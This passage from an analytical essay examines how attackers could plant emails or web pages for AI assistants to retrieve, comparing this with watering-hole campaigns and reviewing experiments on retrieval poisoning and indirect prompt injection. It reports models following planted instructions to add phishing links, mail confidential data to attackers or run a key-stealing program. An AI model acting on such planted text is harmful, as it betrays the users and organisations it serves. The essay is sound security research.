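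*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two weeks of records from a large commercial platform whose AI agents do programming, data analysis and office work. The number of tasks people started rose and fell with the working day, but the intervals between tasks were irregular. Within a session, half the gaps between tasks were shorter than 83 seconds, while 1% were longer than eight hours. An attacker could expect a Tuesday morning to be busy, but could not predict when a particular employee would ask something.

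Since planted text can wait, precise timing matters mainly when an assistant reads only recent material, such as the day's new email.

### Standing routines

With a standing routine, the user sets up a request once and the assistant repeats it. Common examples are a morning briefing, an inbox summary and a scheduled check of a website. An attacker who knows about the routine doesn't have to guess whether the request will come.

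Automatic tasks made up 35.8% of the 1.42 million tasks that Zheng and colleagues studied, and were spread more evenly over the day than the tasks people started. The researchers also grouped repeated runs of the same automated job and calculated the typical gap between runs. Jobs that typically ran at least once every 30 minutes accounted for 88.3% of all recurring tasks. Weighting each job by its number of runs gave a median gap of 5.5 minutes. A job that ran at that pace around the clock would run about 260 times a day.

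These numbers come from one platform, and they don't show how many of the tasks read anything an outsider could have written. The platform also handles automated operations, such as checking every five minutes whether a server is working. A job like that is regular but may give an attacker nowhere to plant content.

An attacker can learn common routines without seeing any logs, because software companies publish them. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), a guide to scheduling tasks in Codex, suggests a morning brief on the previous day's work, a review every Friday and summaries of new files in a folder. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the checklist that comes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs continuously on a user's computer. Under this checklist, the agent rotates through checks of email, the calendar, social media mentions and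 the weather two to four times a day. Users can change the list, but many probably keep at least the email check.

A request to summarize new email especially helps an attacker because it isn't limited to one topic. The outsider's message about parental leave had to resemble the employee's question, but an assistant that reads all new mail will read any message that gets past the spam filter. The hidden text that Barracuda found in phishing emails relied on users regularly asking for such summaries.

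Some agents also return to the same web page on a timer. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. When an OpenClaw user installs the Moltbook add-on, the agent starts downloading a file of instructions from Moltbook's website every 30 minutes, up to 48 times a day, and following them.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to find six changes over 40 days in early 2026, and compared the agents' behavior before and after each one. New posting limits and content filters had immediate effects. Daily posts fell by half after Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March. Agents mostly ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it an explicit checklist step.

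Moltbook wrote the file and users chose to install the add-on, so this was not an attack. Other events on the site could also have contributed to some of the changes. Still, more than 120,000 agents had posted on Moltbook, and anyone who gained control of the file could have sent instructions to every active agent within about half an hour.

### Many people and one person

A request can be almost certain to come from somebody while being very unlikely to come from any particular person. Suppose that each of N people has a chance p of asking a certain question in a given month, and that they ask independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them asks is

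P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each employee has a 0.5% chance of asking a given question in a month, an attacker who targets one person can expect that person to ask in about one month out of 200. The chance that somebody asks in a given month is about 39% for a department of 100 people and over 99% for a company of 1,000. These group figures assume that employees ask independently, but real employees don't. If the company announces a new leave policy, many will ask about it in the same week and few in the weeks after.

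Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, provide the best evidence about individuals. They followed 7,955 WildChat users over time, separating what each person asked for from how they phrased it. For the 2,032 most regular users, two curves fit the averages almost perfectly, where i is the number of conversations a person has started:

kinds of task ≈ 0.645 i + 0.898

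ways of phrasing ≈ 1.004 ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 conversations, the average user had tried about 14 kinds of task but used only three or four ways of phrasing them. People kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate of about two for every three conversations, but their phrasing changed little after about the first five. Users who wrote "please" in any of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

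However, Zhu and colleagues found that different users' phrasing stayed about as far apart after many conversations as it had been at the start. The habits they measured were mostly in the words around a request, such as "please" or "can you", while retrieval depends mainly on the topic of the request, which kept changing. The data also left out plain factual questions, such as one about the number of weeks of parental leave.

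OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found something similar in newer data. Six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. Some growth was inevitable because the count is cumulative, but a doubling suggests that people keep finding new uses, which makes it harder to predict what any one of them will ask next.

Gill and colleagues, however, found that people often repeat themselves. To exploit this, an attacker would need to know what a person had asked before. A coworker or a former partner might know, but a stranger who sends email to thousands of addresses would not.

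### What an outsider can guess

Attackers normally can't see a company's logs, but people in the same situation tend to need the same information. New employees need to know how to get paid, claim expenses and book time off. Tax deadlines are public. If a company announces a change of payroll software, some staff will soon ask how to log in. Organizations also publish lists of frequently asked questions, which are a fair guide to what people will ask an assistant.

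Public collections such as WildChat show how people word their requests, but they cover only people who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access. They are also a poor guide to the private vocabulary of a workplace. An employee may ask about "the Q3 form" or use a nickname for an internal system, and an outsider who doesn't know these terms will write text that matches the request less closely. Zou and colleagues' model had learned from other prompts in the same collection, so its success at predicting prompts is probably an upper estimate of what an outsider could achieve.

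Some kinds of use are hard to anticipate even with good public information. An outsider is unlikely to foresee a question about a contract still under negotiation or a fault in unreleased software. Follow-up questions are also hard to predict, because "what about the second one?" makes sense only to someone who has seen the conversation. Personal conversations vary with recent events in someone's life, although even these can follow the calendar, as they do around Valentine's Day.

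## What watering-hole campaigns show

Attackers exploited people's online habits long before AI assistants existed. In a watering-hole attack, an attacker breaks into a website that the intended victims already visit and waits for them there, as a predator waits where its prey drinks. Security researchers first described the method in detail in 2012. Campaigns since then show how attackers choose sites, how long they can stay on them and how many people they reach. These campaigns are an imperfect guide to content planted for AI assistants, because an assistant doesn't choose pages the way a person does.

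### How the attack works

The attacker starts by working out which sites the targets visit, such as those of business partners, a trade association or a nearby shop. *Catching Predators at Watering Holes* (Alrwais, Yuan and colleagues, 2016) describes how attackers once got into an oil company's network through a restaurant's online menu.

Next, the attacker breaks into one of these sites, preferably one with weak security, and adds code to its pages. The attacker usually has many sites to choose from. Employees of one large company that Alrwais and colleagues studied regularly visited about 121,000 sites, not counting the most popular ones. The company couldn't block them all without disrupting its employees' work, and it had no control over how well the sites were protected.

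The code on an infected page often checks details such as a visitor's location, browser or language to decide whether to attack them. Leaving everybody else alone makes the attack harder to discover. The attack is often an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw and can install malware without the visitor clicking on anything.

### The VOHO campaign

The security company RSA traced all of these steps in VOHO, a spying campaign from the summer of 2012. The journalist Brian Krebs identified five of the compromised sites from old server logs (Krebs on Security, 2012). They belonged to a Massachusetts bank, a county government in Maryland, the Carter Center, the National Democratic Institute and the broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Each site silently sent its visitors to a Toronto curling website that the attackers had also compromised and used to host their exploits.

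*The VOHO Campaign*, a set of RSA slides by Elisan, groups the sites by region and profession. Some would attract people in finance around Boston, and others people in government and education around Washington. Two more groups were aimed at the defense industry and at political activists. The attackers only had to expect that people in Boston's financial industry would visit a local bank's website sooner or later, without knowing when any particular banker would open it.

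The code on the curling site looked for Windows computers running Internet Explorer and checked for three brands of antivirus software and eight languages. The exploit then installed a program that gave the attackers remote control of the computer. At first the attackers used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had not yet patched. From July 16 to 18 they used a Java flaw that Oracle had patched less than a month earlier.

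RSA found that the compromised sites had redirected 32,160 computers from 731 organizations. Of those computers, 3,934 (12%) downloaded the exploit files, a rate RSA considered very successful.

The true infection rate could be lower or higher. RSA took a download as a sign that the exploit had worked, but antivirus software may have stopped some infections afterwards. But the checks ran after the redirect, so the 32,160 probably include many visitors who failed them. Among computers the attackers could use, the success rate was probably above 12%.

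Choosing sites by region and profession also targeted people only roughly. Internet service providers are by far the largest group in Elisan's breakdown of the compromised computers by industry. Many of those computers probably belonged to customers connecting from home, some of whom may have had nothing to do with finance, government or defense.

### How long attackers stay

Alrwais and colleagues searched archived copies of about 61,000 websites, mostly from 2010 to 2015, with a system called Eyeson that flags unusual changes to a site. They confirmed 17 new watering holes and six new campaigns. Public reports had named only 29 watering holes at the time. Almost half of the 17 new watering holes were the sites of nongovernmental organizations, mostly concerned with human rights and free speech.

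Some compromises lasted for years, including one on a site of the Democratic Party of Hong Kong that lasted from 2012 until 2015. The researchers also dated 11 campaigns, including several already known, and observed durations from one day to nine months, with a median of 1.3 months. These durations are minimums because the archive has gaps.

Attackers compromised political sites repeatedly but rarely compromised a company site more than once. They compromised the Carter Center's site at least five times. The Hong Kong party's site showed ten different compromises, though some of these may have been the same attackers updating their code. Alrwais and colleagues suggest that volunteers or small teams run most of the political sites and protect them less well. Four of the organizations ran server software two years out of date, and some owners cleaned only part of a site, leaving malicious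 code on other pages.

How long planted content lasts matters most when people rarely ask the relevant question. Suppose a question comes up at random, once a year on average. The chance that somebody asks it while a planted text is still there is about 10% if the text lasts 1.3 months and about 95% if it lasts three years. An email could easily last three years, because many people never delete old mail.

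### Choosing among visitors

Attackers can select visitors quite precisely. Alrwais and colleagues repeatedly checked the site of a Canadian software company from university internet addresses and found nothing suspicious. After they moved their equipment to a supercomputing center in San Diego, the same site sent them code that profiles visitors. The researchers suspect the attackers were targeting people in industry and ignoring academics.

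*Recent Cases of Watering Hole Attacks, Part 2*, from Japan's computer emergency response team (JPCERT/CC), describes a 2023 Japanese case in which a media-related website served malware only to visitors logged in with one specific account. The page displayed a maintenance notice and downloaded a file, which the visitors had to open themselves. Once installed, the malware contacted the attackers' server only between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays. The attackers presumably wanted its traffic to blend in with ordinary office-hours traffic, using the victims' routines for concealment too.

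How selective an attack is depends on what the attacker wants. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a set of iPhone exploits through several owners. In the summer of 2025, a suspected Russian spying group placed the exploits on many Ukrainian websites, including online shops and sellers of industrial equipment, to attack only selected iPhone users in one location. By the end of the year, a group seeking money was using the same exploits on fake Chinese finance sites to attack iPhone users anywhere.

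Attackers can also select visitors at random. AWS's *Amazon disrupts watering hole campaign by Russia's APT29* describes how APT29, a hacking group associated with Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, compromised websites and redirected only about 10% of their visitors to an imitation of a routine security check. The attackers tried to get these visitors to approve a new device on their Microsoft accounts.

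The random draw served to conceal the campaign, not to pick out valuable victims, and AWS calls the campaign opportunistic. Someone who inspected an infected page once had about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The attackers could still reach most of the people who came every day. If the code made a fresh draw on every visit, someone who opened the page on each of the 21 working days in a month had an 89% chance of at least one redirect.

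### Campaigns in 2026

In July 2026, South Korean agencies warned that state-backed attackers were infecting visitors to trusted Korean websites. *Operation Double Barrel*, a report by the Korean security company AhnLab, describes attacks from 2025 to mid-2026 through the sites of media organizations, schools, health care providers and manufacturers. The attackers exploited flaws in security software that Koreans install to use financial and institutional websites, so they could predict which programs their targets would have as well as which sites their targets would visit. One piece of code ran only in Whale, a browser from the Korean company Naver (Paganini, *South Korea Warns of State-Backed Watering Hole Attacks*, 2026).

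AhnLab found 15 legitimate sites that served as watering holes and evidence of related attacks at 72 organizations in 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Watering Hole* news collection. The attackers also sent targeted phishing emails, so some of the 72 may not have been attacked through the 15 sites. Several of the sites had used the same web development and management company, and AhnLab thinks the attackers may have got in through that company.

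SecurityWeek reported that Lazarus, a North Korean group, had already used this approach in Operation SyncHole, attacking at least six South Korean organizations through watering holes and flaws in locally required software. In October 2026, Kaspersky's *Dissecting Operation FlashHole, a complex attack by Lazarus* described another attack that combined the two. Users can't easily change a habit that their banks and government require, even after attackers discover it.

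In a much shorter attack in April 2026, attackers replaced the download links on CPUID, a site that offers popular tools for examining a computer's hardware. Kaspersky's *CPU-Z / HWMonitor watering hole infection* (2026) dates the attack from about 15:00 UTC on April 9 to about 10:00 UTC on April 10, or about 19 hours. Kaspersky found more than 150 victims in its own data, and the real total is presumably higher.

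These people came to the site to download a program and ran the infected version themselves, so the attackers didn't have to lure them there or exploit a flaw in their browsers. Steady demand for the program made up for the short time available, but it didn't select for a particular kind of victim. Most were private individuals, although some worked in retail, manufacturing, telecommunications and other industries.

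In the autumn, APT29 used watering holes to attack phones. Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* describes attacks through compromised websites, imitations of real ones and Plerdy, a compromised Ukrainian web analytics service. Thousands of sites load Plerdy's code. *APT29 Watering Holes Target Unpatched iPhones and Android Devices* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that hundreds of these sites exposed their visitors to attack between August 27 and September 3. Sekoia did not say how many phones the attackers infected. The attackers matched the exploit to each phone, but every flaw they used already had a patch, so phones with current software were safe.

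*Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (Markovic, 2026) gives more detail on the possible targets. The compromised sites included those of a Ukrainian gas producer and a trade association for the American chemical industry. One imitation site copied a luxury hotel near Downing Street, perhaps to target visiting diplomats. The choice of an Australian medical clinic was harder to explain, but Sekoia suspected, with low confidence, that the attackers were after specific patients or staff.

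Sekoia also couldn't tell whether the attackers wanted visitors to particular sites or meant to infect as many phones as possible and look for valuable data afterwards. The second possibility would fit a change in what they stole. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) described attacks through Mongolian government websites, with APT29 as the suspected attacker. The code in those attacks took cookies, the small files that keep users logged in, only for certain websites. Mascellino reports that the code used in 2026 took every cookie in the browser. Attackers who can sort through stolen data later have less need to choose their victims carefully at the start.

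Attackers can also time their attacks to dates they know in advance. TibCERT's *His Holiness The Dalai Lama's 91st Birthday* (2026), from the Tibetan community's computer emergency team, describes malicious code in 18 posts on a Tibetan website in July 2026. The Dalai Lama's birthday is on July 6, and TibCERT has repeatedly seen Chinese state-linked groups step up their attacks around important Tibetan dates. The team received 49 incident reports that quarter and thinks the true number of incidents was much higher. People may also report more incidents when they expect trouble.

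### Attacks that go unnoticed

All of these are attacks that somebody discovered. Alrwais and colleagues found signs of compromise on about 3,200 of the sites they monitored, but they needed evidence of the attackers' intent to tell which were watering holes. They sent 30 sites to a security company with experience of such attacks. In three months, that company and others analyzed 20 and confirmed seven watering holes. The other ten watering holes in the study came from searching for traces of attacks that analysts already knew about. Nobody knows how many of the remaining compromised sites were watering holes.

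An attacker's intent is hard to judge. Attackers compromised one website for iPhone developers twice, and analysts concluded that one attack was aimed at employees of Apple and Google, while the other was an ordinary attack on anyone who visited. If analysts judge intent partly by who visits a site, then the claim that watering holes appear on sites with valuable visitors is partly circular.

Known cases probably also overrepresent long attacks. If an archive saves a page every 30 days, a one-day compromise has only about a 1 in 30 chance of being recorded, while one that lasts 30 days or more will always be recorded. So the median of 1.3 months may overstate how long a typical attack lasts, even though gaps in the archive make each measured duration a minimum.

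Careless attackers are easier to find, too. Kaspersky detected the CPUID attack as soon as it began, because the attackers had reused malware and servers from a campaign in March. A more careful group might have gone unnoticed for longer and infected more people.

### What carries over to assistants

| Step | Watering-hole attack | Planted content |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a habit | Which sites the targets visit | What users ask and which sources the assistant searches |
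| Choose a place | A weakly protected site | Any source that outsiders can write to |
| Wait | Until a target opens the page | Until a request retrieves the text |
| Choose victims | By location, browser or login | By the topic of the text or the address on an email |
| Deliver | An exploit or a deceptive page | Text that the model follows or repeats |

The attacker waits in both cases, and watering-hole campaigns show that waiting works. Attackers have repeatedly prepared for visits without knowing exactly when they would happen, and some of their code stayed in place for months or years. This supports the reply to Yar's objection about disordered time online. It is weaker evidence of how long planted content lasts, because security companies can inspect a hacked public page more easily than an email in a private mailbox.

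Planting content for an AI assistant gives an attacker only some of the borrowed trust that a watering-hole attack does. An attacker who hacks a legitimate site benefits from its reputation with visitors and with the filters that companies use to block suspicious sites. Alrwais and colleagues found that attackers increasingly kept their malicious files on other hacked but legitimate sites, since newly registered web addresses tend to arouse suspicion. The outsider's email about parental leave has no such reputation. It becomes more credible only when the assistant combines it with the official policy in a single answer, and the employee is then trusting the assistant rather than the sender.

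Planted content may make it easier to choose victims. A text about changing a supplier's bank details will mostly reach people who deal with suppliers, so the attacker needs no code to check who they are. The attacker can also write instructions that apply only under certain conditions and leave the model to judge whether they are met. But the attacker can't verify as much as a script in a browser can, and usually won't know whether the assistant has read the text.

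### Where the comparison breaks down

People mostly reach a watering hole by habit. Somebody who reads a trade association's news every morning will load whatever code is on that page. An assistant that searches the web may never have opened the association's site before, and may not open it tomorrow if another page matches the question better. Planted content therefore has to compete with other pages to be among the documents the model reads, which a hacked page doesn't have to do once a visitor has arrived. VOHO's 12% is a share of the computers that had already reached the attackers' site, so it can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would retrieve planted text.

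Retrieval also exposes people to sites they have never visited. Employees who visit only a few familiar websites are fairly safe from watering holes on other sites. If they ask an assistant the questions they used to look up on those familiar websites, it may draw on a page they have never heard of.

The comparison works best for assistants that return to a fixed source, as the agents on Moltbook do. They depend on Moltbook's instruction file much as thousands of websites depend on Plerdy's code.

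Unlike watering-hole campaigns, attacks on AI assistants can use text in place of a software exploit. VOHO's exploits needed particular Microsoft or Java software, and the 2026 attacks on phones failed against current versions. Software companies can patch such flaws, but no equivalent patch exists for a model's tendency to confuse instructions with data. Text is also less reliable than an exploit, which usually works on any computer that has the flaw. A model may follow a planted instruction once and ignore it the next time.

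Some ordinary watering-hole attacks, such as APT29's fake security check and the Japanese maintenance page, already relied on text to persuade a person to do something. With an assistant, the attacker has to get the model to act instead.

A Chinese case comes even closer to planting instructions for an assistant, because in both the attacker tries to use access that the victim already has. In January 2015, attackers compromised the Chinese-language site of Reporters Without Borders without installing anything on visitors' computers. Alrwais and colleagues found that the page got visitors' names, addresses and phone numbers from popular Chinese websites where many of them were logged in, potentially even when a visitor was using software to stay anonymous.

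Finally, an attacker may not need to break into anything. The outsider in the parental leave example only had to send an email, and anyone can publish a web page, so people without the skills of APT29 or Lazarus can plant content too. Investigators also lose some of the evidence they rely on. They can compare a hacked site with earlier, clean copies, but a page the attacker owns may have been malicious from the day it appeared.

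Attackers may still find it worthwhile to compromise established sites. A new page has no reputation, so a search engine might rank it too low for an assistant to find. In 2026, APT29 broke into some sites and imitated others. Attackers might use both methods when an assistant answers questions from the open web, but when it answers from a mailbox, sending an email is much easier.

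## Experiments on whether ordinary questions retrieve planted text

An attacker who guesses a question correctly still fails if the assistant answers it from other documents. Most early experiments on indirect prompt injection did not test this, because they made sure the model read the planted text. Newer experiments hide planted text among thousands or millions of ordinary documents and then ask ordinary questions. In these experiments, retrieval depends heavily on how well the attacker anticipated the question and how many good documents already answer it.

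### Tests that skip retrieval

Chang and colleagues describe tests in which the user asks about the latest email, and experiments in which the document collection contained only one text, which was malicious. In other experiments, the user's question had to include words that the attacker had chosen.

Some newer tests still work this way. In *LivePI* (2026), the user tells an agent to check the five most recent emails and reply, and the attacker's email is one of them. This setup is realistic for a morning summary of new mail, but it does not measure whether an employee's question about parental leave would retrieve an outsider's email that is weeks old and sits among thousands of others.

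### One planted text per question

Chang and colleagues ran their experiments on 11 public document collections that researchers normally use to compare search methods. The collections range from thousands of documents to 8.8 million and cover subjects such as finance, medicine and fact checking. For each collection, the team took 100 questions and planted one text per question. They counted a success if the search ranked that text among its top five results.

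The researchers first planted a plain instruction telling the model to answer "Yes" whatever the question. The search never retrieved it in any collection. They then added about ten tokens to the instruction, tuned to each question. The search then retrieved the planted text for 94% of questions on average, and for more than 97% in eight of the 11 collections. Shorter additions did worse, averaging 63% with five tokens and 28% with three.

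Better embedding models did not help keep out planted text. Chang and colleagues repeated the test on the finance collection with eight models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Voyage AI, and tuned text reached the top five results almost every time.

Plain text scored badly because an order to answer "Yes" has nothing to do with the subject of any question. The outsider's email is about parental leave, so this result is a poor guide to how it would rank. In a smaller test, Chang and colleagues planted false statements that addressed each question, without any tuning. The search ranked them in the top five for 46% of questions in one collection, 56% in another and 100% in a third. An attacker who plants false information may therefore need no technical skill, because a false answer is already close in meaning to the question.

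### Competition from good documents

A planted text p ranks among the top K results for a question q if

sim(q, p) > s_K(q)

where s_K(q) is the score of the Kth-best legitimate document. Chang and colleagues call this score the level of competition. Adding a million documents about other subjects leaves it unchanged, so the size of a collection shouldn't matter much. Their results fit this:

| Collection | Documents | Questions that retrieved the tuned text |
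|---|---|---|
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 26,000 | 100% |
| FiQA (finance) | 58,000 | 97.8% |
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 171,000 | 87.6% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 4.6 million | 100% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 5.4 million | 99.8% |
| MS MARCO (web passages) | 8.8 million | 74.0% |

Competition from legitimate documents explains the difference in success rates better than collection size does. MS MARCO is the largest collection and had the lowest rate, but the attack almost always succeeded in FEVER and DBPedia, which are also very large. In MS MARCO, the fifth-best legitimate document scored 0.75 on average when the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 when it failed. In a medical collection where every attack succeeded, the average was only about 0.64. These figures compare different questions, which may also differ in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an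 experiment that added or removed legitimate documents for the same question.

Suppose the company in the parental leave example has one official policy and nothing else on the subject. The fifth-best match for the question might then be a document about sick pay, and the outsider's email only has to match better than that to get into the top five. If the company also has a leave calculator, a guide for managers, an application form and a page of common questions, the email has to match the question better than one of these.

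### Data voids

Researchers who study disinformation call a subject with little reliable content a data void. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids. One was "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a made-up term for places where tracking technology is switched off. They published a page of harmless false claims about each subject on the live web and, 25 days later, asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the subjects.

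The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 responses, nearly always as a cited source. Only 27% of the responses that cited the page or used its content gave any warning or expressed doubt. Asking in a skeptical tone made warnings more common but did not reliably keep the page out of the answer.

Weak competition wasn't enough, because the search engine also had to find the page. Pages on a website more than six years old appeared in 56% of responses, pages on new websites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 29%, and pages on new websites that they had not submitted never appeared. One page that made a false claim about a heavily reported news story appeared in only one of nine responses. This is consistent with the competition explanation, though one page is weak evidence.

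Guerra and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already persuaded people to ask about the subject, for example by praising an invented supplement in a forum for parents. An attacker who invents a term doesn't have to guess what people will ask, but must get them interested in it. When the researchers used more of the planted page's vocabulary in the questions, the success rate rose from 29–32%, depending on the model, to 38–39%.

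Data voids also occur outside experiments. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) examined claims that Russian outlets were flooding the web with falsehoods so that chatbots would repeat them. Only 5% of the chatbots' responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, mostly describing them as unverified or disputed. The researchers attributed these cases to data voids. Lawfare describes false stories linking Ukraine's president to luxury properties, such as a hotel and casino in Cyprus. Several leading chatbots repeated such stories as fact in tests by the company NewsGuard. It is much easier for planted stories to dominate coverage of a named hotel that few reliable sources discuss than coverage of Ukrainian politics in general.

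Data voids are less useful to attackers because few people ask about them. *The AI Slop Loop*, by lilyraynyc, recounts how a BBC journalist published an article naming himself the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Within a day, Google's AI products and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Claude was not. Google replied that very few people would ever search for this.

Whether a void is worth filling depends on how likely people are to ask about it and how likely the assistant is to retrieve the planted page. In a hypothetical example, if 20 people a month ask about an obscure subject and the assistant retrieves the planted page 60% of the time, the page is retrieved 12 times. If 10,000 people a month ask a common question and the assistant retrieves the planted page only 1% of the time, it is retrieved 100 times. The best question for an attacker is one that many people ask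 and few documents answer well, such as how to log in to payroll software that a company introduced last week. Breaking news also raises questions of this kind, and Guerra and colleagues found that targeting it gave planted pages the best odds of any strategy they tested.

### Keyword search and re-ranking

Chang and colleagues tested only search that relies entirely on embeddings. Many commercial systems also match keywords, and many use re-ranking, in which a second model compares the question with each of the top results and reorders them.

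*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that a simple combination of keyword and embedding search blocked every attack in which the attacker used the embedding model's internal calculations to tune the text. But Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, found that combined search did little to stop pages written around a known question, which reached the top ten in 92% of test cases, compared with 94% for keyword search alone. The results probably differ because the pages in *SearchInject* contained the question's words, which text tuned to an embedding model need not contain.

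In *SearchInject*, planted text reached the top results but caused no confirmed harm. In 104 further cases, two small models read the planted instructions, and the researchers could not confirm that either model ever followed them. However, these models answered only 38% to 52% of ordinary questions correctly, so they may have been too weak to follow the instructions.

Re-ranking seems to help more. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested existing attacks on a system that used Llama 3 8B, a small and fairly old model. Planted instructions succeeded for 67.2% of questions without re-ranking, but for 2.4% with one re-ranker and 4.6% with another. The researchers had also attached the user's question to every candidate document, so a planted text gained nothing by copying the question.

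False statements held up much better, falling from 37.0% to 27.6% and 30.2%. A re-ranker scores documents by how well they answer the question, and a false document can score highly. Yang and colleagues also designed a stronger attack that needed only one planted document to work against re-rankers, although the full version requires a copy of the re-ranker.

An attacker who tunes text also needs to know, or guess correctly, which embedding model the assistant uses. When Chang and colleagues tuned text on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, it worked well on other Qwen models, but OpenAI's model retrieved it only 10% of the time. Text tuned on OpenAI's model was retrieved 74% of the time on average across the models. Employees rarely know which embedding model their company's assistant uses, and outsiders are even less likely to know.

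### Ten questions about one mailbox

Chang and colleagues also tested the whole sequence from a question to a harmful action. They used one employee's mailbox from a public collection of emails from Enron, the American energy company. An AI model read the mailbox and wrote ten questions the employee might often ask, such as how to handle missing deals reported by brokers. The researchers planted one email for each question and repeated every test five times.

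The assistant could search the mailbox, send emails, look up contacts and run programs. In one version a single agent did everything. In another, several agents divided the work, with one searching the mail and another running programs.

Tuned emails reached the top five in at least 98% of cases. In most tasks, emails that just repeated the user's question always reached the top five too. In one task, however, they did so only 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini, because the rest of the planted text matched the question poorly. Knowing the question was therefore often enough to get an email into the top five without tuning.

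What happened next varied a great deal. These are the results for emails that contained both the question and a tuned addition:

| Harmful result | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the attacker's answer | 16% | 4% |
| It adds a phishing link to an email | 84% | 74% |
| It copies the planted instructions into an email | 18% | 64% |
| It sends a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
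| A single agent runs a harmful program | 2% | 22% |
| A group of agents runs a harmful program | 80% | 36% |

The harmful program sent a private login key to the attacker. GPT-4o almost never ran it when working alone but usually did when working in a group of agents. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran programs trusted code from another agent because it received neither the planted email nor the user's question.

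The agents often rewrote questions before searching. When the user asked how many deal discrepancies occurred each day and which types were most common, one agent searched for just "deal discrepancies". This may help an attacker who has guessed the subject but not the wording, because the planted text then has fewer details to match, but it hurts an attacker who has matched the user's exact words.

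### Results for newer models

OpenAI has released many stronger models since GPT-4o came out in 2024. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested newer models on what appears to be legal work, with malicious instructions in the material they handled. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions in 58% to 59% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.5% to 12.5%, depending on the software running the agent.

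Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, ran a slower attack on 29 model versions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in October 2026. A planted document contained a fake company rule that all outgoing mail must also go to an outside address. The agent first looked up company rules and could save them to its memory. In a later session, the user asked it to draft a project status email.

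Seven of the 29 versions sent the confidential material to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 others did so less often. None of Anthropic's versions sent it in more than one run in ten.

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but this was because the user had asked only for a draft, so they sent hardly any emails. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked it in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in five and Haiku 4.5 in six.

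The sender can also matter. In *ClawSafety* (2026), agents rejected every request from an unknown email address, however the attacker phrased it, but some requests that seemed to come from a manager succeeded. If an employee's assistant behaved like this, it might retrieve the outsider's email about parental leave and still refuse to act on it. It might be less careful with a false statement that contains no request.

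These results provide little evidence about retrieval. Leong's collection contained only three documents, two of them malicious, so the agent was sure to find the planted text. The data-void study did test retrieval with recent commercial products, but it used false claims rather than instructions.

### Fabricated pages that agents accept

*Poisoning the Well*, from the software company Salesforce, shows how much it matters whether an agent has to find a false document. The researchers used 641 difficult questions, each requiring several searches, and had an AI model write a confident article supporting a wrong answer to each. They tested two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with keyword search.

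When the researchers put the false article directly into the search results, the agents gave the wrong answer it supported about 80% of the time. They also searched less and reported more confidence. After finding the article, they tended to stop looking for an answer and look for support for the one they had. They often found none but gave the answer anyway.

When the false articles were mixed with more than 100,000 ordinary documents, the larger model gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time. If it still accepted the articles about 80% of the time, as before, it must have found the relevant one for about 29% of the questions (22.9 / 80). This estimate is rough, partly because the planted answers were mistakes that other AI models had made on the same questions, so the larger model might have made some of them without reading the article.

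The agents did poorly even without false articles. The larger one answered 21.9% of the questions correctly without them and 9.0% with them. An agent that can find the right answer might notice that an article contradicts it, so these results may overstate the danger for stronger models and easier questions.

### How exact a guess has to be

Chang and colleagues measured near-perfect retrieval rates under the assumption that the attacker knows the question. They tuned each text to a question from the test, and in the email experiment those questions came from the user's own mail. One was about how to correct errors in a system called EnPower, and another was about the classification of energy trades in California. A stranger would be unlikely to think of either, although a coworker might.

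*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of several earlier attacks, noting that attackers rarely know what their victims will ask. Its own attack works for any question, but only because the attacker also adds text to the question on its way to the assistant, which someone who can only send an email or publish a web page can't do.

Knowing a question's exact words seems to matter less. Rewording the questions lowered retrieval by less than 10% in most of Chang and colleagues' collections. Salesforce also tried breaking each question into three separate facts and planting a false article about each one. The larger model gave the planted answer 18.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% when the articles addressed the whole question. However, the researchers took the facts from the real questions and planted three times as many articles. An attacker who had to guess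 the facts would presumably do worse.

An attacker who knows only the topic of users' questions can still get planted text retrieved by preparing several passages. *TROPT* (2026) describes ten passages tuned to questions about Harry Potter and planted in a collection of eight million passages. The search ranked them among the top results for most Harry Potter questions.

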